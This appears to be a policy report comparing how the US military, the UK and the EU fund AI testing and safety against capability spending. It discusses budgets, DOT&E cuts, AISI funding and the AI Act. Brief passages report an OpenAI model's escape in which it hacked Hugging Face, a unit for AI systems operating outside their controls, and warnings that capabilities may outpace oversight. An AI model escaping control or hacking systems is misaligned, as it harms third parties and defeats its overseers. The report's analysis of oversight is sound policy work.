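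### How military testing differs from safety research

An operational test checks whether ordinary troops can use a weapon successfully in realistic conditions. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, points out that a weapon can meet every technical specification and still fail. Testers judge a weapon's effectiveness, suitability, lethality and survivability, which includes resistance to enemy jamming and attacks on its software.

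Safety research overlaps with military testing but has a wider scope. A drone that correctly identifies enemy vehicles in 95 of 100 trials at a desert range would pass a test that requires 90. A safety researcher would also want to know whether the drone recognizes the vehicles themselves or only the tracks they leave in sand, because a drone that relies on tracks could attack a farmer's tractor elsewhere. The researcher might also ask whether the drone would still obey an order to turn back after its software learned from new data. A military tester may ask these questions too, but mainly when the answers affect the mission.

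The difference is larger for general-purpose AI. A missile has one purpose, so testers can describe the conditions in which it has to work. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports can also write code, give medical advice or help plan an attack, and testing its summaries reveals little about those other abilities. CAISI's national-security tests cover some of them, but in commercial models, not weapons.

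One advantage of military testing over many AI evaluations is that the services set requirements before a test, so a weapon can fail. Khlaaf and Myers West criticized AI companies for evaluations that lack such thresholds. If DOT&E applied its usual methods to an AI weapon, the testing could be stricter than most civilian model testing, though narrower.

Performance tests cannot settle what a system should be used for. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk, as Denford and colleagues recount. Even if a model passed every reliability test, that dispute could remain unresolved.

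### Assurance work without a visible budget

Two other parts of the Pentagon do work closer to safety research. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, formed in 2022, gives the military services tools and guidance for testing AI. It has also paid for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. In one exercise, which the department announced in January 2025, clinicians and health analysts tested chatbots for military medicine and found hundreds of potential flaws and biases.

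DARPA has funded several programs on whether people can trust AI:

- Explainable AI, which began in 2017, developed ways to show users why a model had reached a conclusion.
- Assured Autonomy looked for ways to keep checking the safety of systems that continue to learn after they enter service.
- Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception worked on defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a pattern on an object that makes a camera system misidentify it.
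- AI Quantified, a more recent program, seeks mathematical guarantees about when a model will perform well.
- SABER, also recent, is building a team to attack battlefield AI and find its weaknesses.

The first two programs could help civilian researchers understand and control AI. The deception work and SABER address the military problem of an enemy trying to defeat the system, though their methods may also protect a hospital's software. These programs are the best evidence that a defense agency will pay for something close to safety research when it expects to depend on AI. But most of them began before the current administration, and DARPA programs usually end after a few years, so their existence is weak evidence of whether funding is rising.

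DARPA's public budget groups projects by broad field, combining assurance research with work on more capable AI. In its AI Action Plan, the White House proposed that DARPA lead a new program on interpretability and control, but none of the $102.5 billion in one-time AI money would go to DARPA. The agency could still pay for such a program from its regular budget.

The FY2027 request also includes $58.7 billion for classified research programs, or 17% of all military research and development. Some of that may pay for AI weapons, and some for testing them. Unclassified AI work can also be hard to trace. The Army had three research lines with "artificial intelligence" in their names, worth $68.2 million in FY2026, and all three are blank for FY2027. The Army may have ended the work or moved it into lines with other names. A weapon's own budget usually includes the cost of testing it, which outsiders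 cannot separate from the cost of engineering.

These gaps make any estimate of the share of military AI spending that goes to safety little more than a guess. Counting the entire operational test request as AI evaluation gives 0.1% of the $102.5 billion and the test money combined, although most of the request concerns other weapons. This figure leaves out nearly all the testing that buyers and manufacturers do themselves. Adding all $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy raises the share to 4.5%, although much of that money is for building software. The true share could be higher still if other budget lines include testing.

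### Reliability against urgency

Rivalry ought to create demand for reliable weapons. A company can profit from a chatbot that makes mistakes, but a drone that gets lost when an enemy jams its signal is useless, and the enemy decides when to jam it. An officer who expects to fight China soon has a strong reason to find such faults before the enemy does.

Some decisions support this argument. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create DOT&E in 1983, during the Cold War, although the Office of Senator Warren attributes the vote to scandals over rifles that had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air defense gun that failed its tests. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Pentagon has called modern testing crucial to delivering weapons faster. DAWG began largely as a testing operation. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said its staff were with companies "testing different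 systems and orchestration tools for autonomy", as ExecutiveGov reported. The military's drone tests have also exposed serious problems, including a series of failures that the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026).

The argument that urgency shortens testing has more direct support, because Hegseth gave speed as a reason for cutting DOT&E. He has also said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. But the cut is weak evidence for the effect of rivalry in particular. Hegseth also said it would save money, and the department later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind it. The same administration cut staff at civilian agencies that had nothing to do with China. The order also applied to every kind of weapon, so AI testing suffered as part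 of a wider cut.

Defenders of the reorganization could argue that a separate office finds faults too late, when they are expensive to fix, and that engineers testing prototypes alongside manufacturers will catch more of them. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it has long wanted programs to involve testers earlier. But the office now has a third of its former positions, so fewer people are available for early testing. By August 2026 the department had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's earlier report on modernizing tests, according to the lawmakers' letter.

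The two arguments are compatible if one applies to testing by buyers and the other to testing by outsiders. Rivalry gives a buyer good reason to look for faults that would lose a battle, but little reason to fund an independent office that could delay a purchase or tell Congress it was a mistake. The FY2027 request follows this pattern. DAWG would receive $54.6 billion to choose, test and buy drones, while the office that is supposed to check such judgments would receive $112.4 million to cover all the military's weapons. Total spending on tests could rise even as independent testing declined.

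This matters more for AI than for most weapons, since a software update can change how a system behaves after it has passed its tests. Repeated checks would need a permanent staff with access to the data, which DOT&E has partly lost. Outsiders also have less information, because by July 31, 2026, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, including those that described which weapons had failed.

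## The United Kingdom: safety institute funding within a growth strategy

Britain spends far more than the United States on its main AI testing body. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million in 2025-26, or about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had at most $10 million in FY2026. But AISI's money comes from a program meant mainly to grow the economy. In 2025 ministers planned to trim the institute's budget while most other science budgets rose, and a year later they announced a large increase.

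### From taskforce to security institute

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began partly as industrial policy. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce was meant to make the technology safe and reliable, but also to build sovereign capability and keep the country globally competitive. It ended up concentrating on the risks of the most advanced models, and in November 2023 it became AISI. The £100 million was initial funding rather than a yearly budget. The government promised to maintain funding at the taskforce's 2024-25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

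In this case money that ministers had justified partly in competitive terms moved toward safety work, which is the opposite of displacement.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He called the change a "logical next step", according to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The institute would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, crime and weapons development, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would collaborate with the defense ministry's science laboratory. Four months later, the American government also dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now called CAISI.

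Research on controlling AI continued under the new, narrower remit. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, with contributions from outside partners, for research on making advanced systems behave as intended. However, officials justified even small grants by their economic benefits. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse and keeping critical systems from failing. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the fund was meant to raise public confidence so that more of the economy would adopt AI. The American institute had made the same argument in 2024.

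### The 2025 settlement

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, is a strategy for growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it at ministers' request. It called for more public computing power, wider use of AI in public services and support for British AI companies. It also recommended that the government expand AISI's research.

The June 2025 spending review provided £2 billion to carry out the plan in full, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. AISI therefore gets 12% of the money, an average of £60 million a year, which is less than it already had.

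That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department at the time, published plans to cut AISI's yearly funding from £66 million to £60 million in 2026-27 and hold it there until 2029-30 (DSIT, 2025). In a footnote, the department described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". The cut is 9% in cash terms, but if prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025-26 prices, a real cut of 16%.

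| Budget line | 2025-26 (£ million) | 2029-30 (£ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | 184 | 400 | +117% |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 720 | +8% |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | −9% |
| Contributions to EU programs | 2,736 | 2,200 | −20% |

Of the nine budget lines that DSIT published, only AISI and the EU contributions were due to be lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The EU line falls largely for technical reasons, such as the end of a scheme that covered British researchers while the country was outside the EU's main research program. Even the National Measurement System, which funds the country's measurement laboratories, would grow by 12%. In 2026-27, the year of AISI's cut, the department's day-to-day budget was to rise by £242.3 million and its capital budget by £722.9 million over the previous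 year's revised plans (Horton, 2026, *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*).

This looks like the harsher form of displacement, in which a safety budget shrinks while capability budgets grow, but there are reasons for caution. The cut to AISI was only £6 million a year, too little to have paid for any of the large capability programs, and the £66 million may have included one-off costs. ARIA, a public body that backs risky long-term projects, also funds safety research and had committed £59 million to a program seeking mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide, because it might move money between years and programs.

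Still, ministers had accepted a plan that recommended expanding AISI's research, but then gave the institute only enough money to continue. On its own, the headline figure of £240 million made the settlement look like an increase.

### Capability money and the risk of double counting

The largest identifiable item in the Action Plan funding is up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which would support what the government called "national AI champions". Another £48 million pays for PhD students. Subtracting these amounts and AISI's £240 million leaves about £1.2 billion for everything else, including a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers. Safety researchers can use such machines too, but the government does not publish a breakdown of the cost by type of research.

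The same review pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and Pinsent Masons listed this as a separate commitment. If none of that money is part of the £2 billion, adding it lowers AISI's share from 12% to just under 9%. However, scientists will use the machine for much besides AI, so counting all the money would overstate AI spending.

In February 2026 UKRI, the country's main public funder of research, committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its biggest single investment area for the period, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This figure includes work that UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, some of which probably belongs to the Action Plan, so adding it to the £2 billion could count some money twice.

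According to the published figures, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit have £740 million of the £2 billion in Action Plan money. UKRI runs neither, so at most about £1.26 billion of that money could also be counted in UKRI's figure.

| Overlap between the two sums | Combined total (£ billion) | AISI's £240 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 6.7% |
| Half of the maximum | 2.97 | 8.1% |
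| The maximum | 2.34 | 10.3% |

These shares probably understate safety spending, because they count everything UKRI funds as capability spending. One of the six priorities in UKRI's strategy is "responsible and trustworthy AI". The others are developing the technology, using it in research, training people, speeding up innovation and building infrastructure. The UK government did not announce how the money would be split among the six, but an even split would give the "responsible and trustworthy AI" priority £267 million, more than AISI's whole settlement.

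Repeated announcements also make it easy to count the same money twice. UKRI's announcement included £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer, both of which ministers had already announced. The Sovereign AI Unit launched in April 2026 with the £500 million from the previous year's review. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* described a new prize fund as "the latest part of Sovereign AI's support", so it is unclear whether the £100 million is extra.

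### The October 2026 package

By October 2026 the UK had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey. Four days before his first Budget, Healey announced a package of AI measures that included "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although other items in the package are clearly yearly sums or three-year totals. The size of the yearly increase therefore depends on the period assumed. Each row below spreads the money evenly over an assumed period and adds it to the £60 million a year that AISI already expected.

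| Years over which AISI receives the £120 million | Annual budget in those years (£ million) | Change from 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | +173% |
| 2 | 120 | +82% |
| 3 | 100 | +52% |
| 4 | 90 | +36% |

On any of these schedules, the new money more than reverses the planned cut while it lasts. If AISI receives all of it by March 2030, its four-year total rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million. Funding for the later years could still change, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another future spending review.

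The share of the package that went to safety is harder to settle. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items with stated totals and arrived at £621 million, a sum that the government itself did not publish. Four security programs account for £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures
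- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend against cyberattacks

The other £206 million consists of £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, £60 million for a research procurement scheme, £30 million for local partnerships, £23 million for an institute on the economics of AI, £18 million for a chip design academy and £15 million for a challenge prize. In the next table, S is the money counted as safety research or evaluation, and C is the rest of the £621 million. Each row adds a program to those above it.

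| What counts as safety | S (£ million) | C (£ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI only | 120 | 501 | 19% |
| Plus the biosecurity laboratory | 220 | 401 | 35% |
| Plus other biosecurity | 285 | 336 | 46% |
| Plus the vulnerability center | 355 | 266 | 57% |
| Plus the Cyber Shield | 415 | 206 | 67% |

Someone arguing that the government put safety first can cite 67%, while a critic can cite 19% from the same list. The headline of a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), went further and described the whole package as security funding, including the chip academy.

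The disagreement is over whether protecting society from the misuse of AI counts as AI safety. A laboratory that detects an engineered virus early could save many lives if a chatbot had helped someone make it, so there is a case for counting the laboratory as preventing serious harm from AI. But it would do the same for a virus made without AI, and its findings would not make a model more controllable. The vulnerability center and the Cyber Shield similarly apply AI to defense, and £25 million of the Shield's money is a fund for British AI and security companies, which is closer to industrial policy. By the definitions used here, AISI's 19% is the better measure of safety research and evaluation, and most of the remaining security money is capability spending with a protective purpose.

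OpenAI and Anthropic together promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical help. Adding the full amount to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the broad share from 67% to 75% without any more public spending. Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that the laboratory will be an independent non-profit organization. However, up to two-thirds of its announced resources would come from two companies whose models AISI tests.

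On Budget day Healey added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for the cyber security of public services. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total at more than £700 million. The new unit counts as safety spending even on a strict definition, because the danger it addresses comes from the AI system itself. Together, the unit and AISI account for £160 million of the £685 million in itemized spending, or 23%. The broader share, which includes all security spending, rises to 70%.

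The package included at least one existing plan, the Shield. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) had described it in July, and October's announcement gave a figure for it.

### Growth, sovereignty and leadership

Growth was one of several reasons ministers gave for the October spending. HM Treasury argued that the country would enjoy AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks, and that managing the risks would give investors "confidence to build here". This argument makes safety a condition of growth, which gives a finance ministry a reason to fund it. It also favors work with visible benefits for businesses, such as cyber defense, over research on problems that may appear only in future models.

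Sovereignty was another reason. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," said Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The announcement named no rival state. The leading AI companies are American, so much of the dependence that worries ministers must be on an ally. This concern differs from American talk of beating China, although both can be used to justify similar spending on chips and domestic companies. Some British language is more competitive. Officials want start-ups supported by the Sovereign AI Unit to "win globally", and SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) linked the unit to the government's hopes of competing "in an intensifying global race".

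Narayan also promised to "ensure Britain leads the world in AI safety and security", and HM Treasury justified AISI's £120 million as keeping the country "at the forefront" of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. Taken literally, this is competitive framing, since the aim is for the country to lead. But competing to be the best at safety gives a government very different incentives from racing to build the most powerful models. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model gains speed by dropping precautions, which would set a country back if it were competing on safety.

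Safety knowledge is also easier to share than a lead in chips or models. If AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the weakness, users in every country benefit. If another government doubled its testing budget, Britain would lose some prestige but probably be safer.

Wanting to lead can still distort an institute's work, because an institute that needs to look influential has reasons to prefer prominent tests of famous models to slow research, and to avoid quarrels with the companies that give it access. Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps the country in touch with the United States and China but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Britain builds few of the leading models, so a respected testing body may be its best way to influence how others develop them. A government could fund the institute generously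 for that influence without ever letting it stop a product.

A researcher who counts competitive phrases in policy documents should record "lead in safety" separately from "lead in AI". Counting them together would make the British government look more like the American one than it is, and could hide opposite effects on safety budgets.

### Why the funding rose

Arguments about growth and sovereignty were already prominent in 2025, when ministers planned to cut AISI, and ministers had already adopted the language of security when they renamed the institute. None of these arguments alone can explain why the government changed course in October 2026.

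Security incidents are a more likely reason for the package. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked it to concern about cyber risks and to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. These probably included the July escape in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, noted that the announcement followed a week in which flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, had taken government sites across Europe offline. Narayan had also told the BBC that some public bodies had 500 security flaws that were unknown until AI tools detected them.

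The Treasury published its plans within days of the PHP flaws, too soon for the flaws to have shaped most of the package. Ministers had also begun presenting AI as a security problem earlier in the month. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures, and Narayan gave a speech on the same theme at Imperial College London. The flaws gave Healey a vivid example to support decisions he had probably already made, much as the OpenAI incident gave Jay Obernolte one when he argued for CAISI.

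The change of prime minister may have mattered as well. Burnham said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. If Britain wants other countries to agree on controls, it has a diplomatic reason to strengthen the institute that made its reputation in the field. The incidents, the new leadership and the approaching presidency all came within a few months, so it is impossible to tell from the budget record how much each mattered.

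On November 29, 2026, after AISI had been funded, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the Prime Minister in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read these passages to a committee of senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the directors also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

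The letter cannot have caused the October increase, though AISI's directors may have given ministers similar advice in private. It is better evidence of AISI's priorities. Twenty-one months after the government put "security" in the institute's name, the directors warned the Prime Minister about losing control of AI, a danger that could come from any country's models. The renaming ended AISI's work on bias but did not turn the institute into an office that mainly measures foreign competitors. However, AISI has an interest in persuading ministers that the problem it studies is serious, and Burnham chose which passages to read aloud.

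Burnham called AISI a "global asset", credited Sunak with founding it and said Britain did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom". He then proposed principles for other governments to consider, including human control at every level and checks by independent experts, who might work inside AI companies. Such checks would need many more skilled testers than voluntary testing does. If governments adopted these checks, AISI could need more money than even its enlarged budget provides. DSIT had set most of that budget in 2025 to continue the institute's existing work.

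## The European Union: competitiveness funds and the AI Office

The European Union funds AI through several common programs rather than a single budget like the one that pays for Britain's AISI. It employs a small team to supervise the most advanced models and requires companies by law to do much of the testing at their own expense. Since 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has launched a series of AI spending plans in the name of competitiveness. It has also persuaded the EU's lawmakers to delay part of the law.

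### Where the money comes from

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027. Its research program, Horizon Europe, has €95.5 billion to cover all fields of science, according to The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence*. Some non-members, including the United Kingdom, pay to take part. A smaller program, Digital Europe, helps businesses and public bodies adopt technology. Agence Europe's *EU provides €1.3 billion for development of “strategic” AI technologies* reported that Digital Europe's 2025–2027 plan was meant to serve "the continent's technological sovereignty". Supercomputers come mainly from EuroHPC, a joint venture funded by the EU, national governments and companies.

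The EU's totals leave out what member states spend on AI themselves. France, for example, set up a national institute for evaluating AI in 2025. In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment over the following decade. The common budget was to supply €1 billion a year of this from 2021. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that nobody had made clear how much the member states would contribute. Any safety share calculated from EU accounts therefore describes only the common budget.

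Even the EU's common spending on AI is in dispute. The auditors found that the EU fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for 2021 and 2022 because Horizon Europe started late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), which implies spending of about €1.4 billion. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) put the figure for the same two years at more than €3 billion. The Commission counted money offered in calls for proposals, and it tags the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, so its total may include medical or climate projects that use AI as a tool. For the same amount of safety spending, using the Commission's total instead of the auditors' would cut safety's share by more than half.

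### From the Draghi report to InvestAI

European officials were using competitive language well before 2024. The 2018 and 2021 plans aimed to make the EU a global leader in ethical and secure AI. The auditors also used the language of a race when they criticized the Commission. Mihails Kozlovs, who led their 2024 audit, warned of "a risk that the winner takes it all".

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He called Europe's slow growth an "existential challenge" and estimated that the EU needed €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year across the whole economy, much of which he expected to come from private investors. He complained that the EU's many technology laws held companies back. A month later, the member states' ambassadors agreed that AI needed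 more investment but thought the increase could fit within the existing EU budget, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants “more investment” in AI*.

The largest figure came in February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris. She promised to "mobilise" €200 billion to make Europe "an AI continent". Most of that sum was never going to come from the EU budget:

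1. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through a separate industry initiative called AI Champions, according to Protothema's *European Commission* (2025). That leaves €50 billion for InvestAI itself.
2. The only part of the remainder with a stated purpose is a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The fund would mix public and private money, with the EU budget absorbing some of the risk for other investors.
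3. The EU's initial contribution would come from existing programs such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Member states could add money from the EU funds they receive for regional development.

The announcement gave no amount for the EU's own contribution, but a scheme from the year before suggests it could be small. In 2024 the Commission expected €100 million of EU support for AI start-ups to attract another €1 billion, a public share of one-eleventh. At the same ratio, the €20 billion fund would need about €1.8 billion of public money, less than 1% of the €200 billion headline figure. The actual public contribution is likely to be higher because the Commission also plans direct grants for gigafactories, but nothing in the announcement suggests it would come close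 to €50 billion.

Some of the private money might also have gone into European AI without InvestAI. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the €200 billion with an American appropriation, or to use it as the total when calculating the share of funding that goes to safety.

### The plans that followed

Two months later, the European Commission set out its strategy in more detail in the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). It declared that the "global race for leadership in AI is far from over" and noted that the EU lags behind the United States and China in data centers. The plan put total investment in AI Factories, public supercomputing centers with support for AI developers, at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. The Commission had already called this the largest public investment in AI in the world. However, the sum includes supercomputers that also serve other sciences, and it combines EU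 and national money.

The plan predicts that the next generation of models will bring a leap toward AGI, but the actions it lists for computing, data, adoption and skills include no research program on controlling such systems. The closest equivalents are facilities where companies can test AI products for hospitals, farms or factories before selling them. These facilities may catch unreliable products, but they are not designed to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

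In October 2025 the European Commission published its *Apply AI Strategy* on the use of AI in industry and public services. The strategy opens with AI's promise to "reshape entire industries". To carry it out, the Commission drew around €1 billion from existing programs and expected this to attract further investment.

The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034 that would absorb 14 existing programs. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 01/2026* (2026) describes the fund as a way to "bolster European competitiveness and resilience" and as partly a response to the Draghi report. The fund and the next Horizon Europe would together have €409 billion, or 21% of the EU's proposed budget. The part for "digital leadership," which covers much more than AI, would have €54.8 billion. Governments and the European Parliament still have to approve the fund. According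 to EUobserver, negotiators were aiming in January 2026 for an agreement by the end of the year.

| Plan | Headline amount | EU budget money | Money from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories and supercomputers, 2021–2027 | €10 billion | Part of the total; no split given | National governments |
| InvestAI, 2025 | €200 billion | Existing programs at first; no amount given | €150 billion from industry, plus unspecified public and private money |
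| GenAI4EU, 2024–2027 | About €700 million | All | Private partners may add more |
| Apply AI, 2025 | About €1 billion | All, from existing programs | Hoped for, no total given |
| Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe, 2028–2034 | €409 billion | All, if approved | Hoped for, no total given |

These amounts can't be added together. GenAI4EU funds research on generative AI for particular industries, and the Commission planned to continue it as part of Apply AI. The InvestAI money would come partly from the same programs. The auditors also complained that the Commission had not explained how much private and national money the Competitiveness Fund would raise, or how it would track EU and national funding for the same sectors.

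The EU's 2025 plans mostly rename or redirect money from a budget that governments had agreed years earlier, which suggests that competitive framing did not bring in large amounts of new EU money for the years before 2028. The framing may still have changed which projects receive the existing money, and it could have a bigger effect on the next seven-year budget, which the EU is negotiating after the turn toward competitiveness.

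### What the EU pays for safety

The European AI Office, which the Commission set up internally in 2024, both promotes AI in Europe and enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so its total budget would be a poor measure of safety spending. In 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the team that evaluates models.

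The Commission estimates that other new AI Office posts cost about €101,000 a year for each contract employee and €188,000 for each permanent official. At those rates, staffing a safety unit of 40 people would cost roughly €4 million to €7.5 million a year. That is at most about a tenth of AISI's budget, although AISI's budget also covers computing and grants.

The office also buys technical help to assess general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, covering risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These contracts count as evaluation even under the strictest definition. If the office spent the full €9 million in a single year, the contracts and the safety unit's salaries would cost at most €16.5 million, less than 2% of the €1 billion a year that the EU aims to spend on AI.

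Two other kinds of spending would raise that share. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, studies how to classify and assess AI models and has tracked national AI strategies. It receives most of its money through the EU's general research programs, so there is no separate figure for its spending on AI safety.

Horizon Europe also funds research on "trustworthy AI", which could be worth far more than the AI Office's contracts. In its reply to the auditors, the Commission said this research improves the accuracy, robustness, reliability, safety and transparency of AI, but gave no amount. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other AI research, as an earlier project shows. In 2020 the EU gave about €12 million over several years to TAILOR, a university network on the foundations of trustworthy AI. Its researchers worked on combining learning with reasoning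 and optimization, which might make systems easier to verify but could also make them more capable. Only part of the grant can therefore be counted as safety research.

The word "trustworthy" also serves a commercial purpose. In the same reply, the Commission hoped that European companies would stand out in "international competition for the most secure, transparent and trustworthy AI system". In the Action Plan it called safety "a selling point". Like Britain's wish to lead in AI safety, this competitive framing gives a government a reason to pay for safety work, provided that customers care about safety.

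### Making companies pay

The EU's main AI safety measure is a law, the AI Act, rather than a spending program. The act, which took effect in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate inside medical devices. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, and make sure the systems are robust and people can oversee them.

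Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk, its developer has to test it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any risks found. The developer also has to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Public budgets don't include what companies spend on this work.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and inspect source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and AISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers, so a euro spent on the AI Office could lead to more testing than a euro spent on either of them.

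The safety share is a poor measure of private spending prompted by regulation. Suppose a government spends €20 million on safety and €980 million on capability, a safety share of 2%. It then passes a law that causes companies to spend €100 million on tests they would otherwise have skipped. Counting that money as safety spending raises the share to about 11%. But the total should then include companies' other AI spending too, and if they spend €20 billion on building AI, the share falls to less than 0.6%. Private testing is therefore better reported alongside the public share than included in it.

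Nobody knows how much testing the AI Act has added. Leading developers tested their models before the law required it, so only the extra testing counts as an effect of the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, though companies may treat some of the requirements as paperwork. But a developer that runs an additional test for European regulators can use the result everywhere, so the benefits may extend well beyond the EU.

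Private testing doesn't remove the need for public evaluators, since a developer has an interest in passing its own tests. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

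### Delaying the law while adding staff

The Commission began talking about simplifying the AI Act in the Action Plan of April 2025, less than a year after the law took effect. In November it proposed amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which it presented as part of a program to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens" on people, businesses and governments. The Commission estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

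It also gave practical reasons for a delay. Some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards for companies were late. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Requiring companies to comply before anyone had explained how might have increased their legal costs more than it improved safety.

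The amendments became law on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission had wanted to link the new dates to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates (listed in Leaseurope, 2026).

| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
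| High-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | None |

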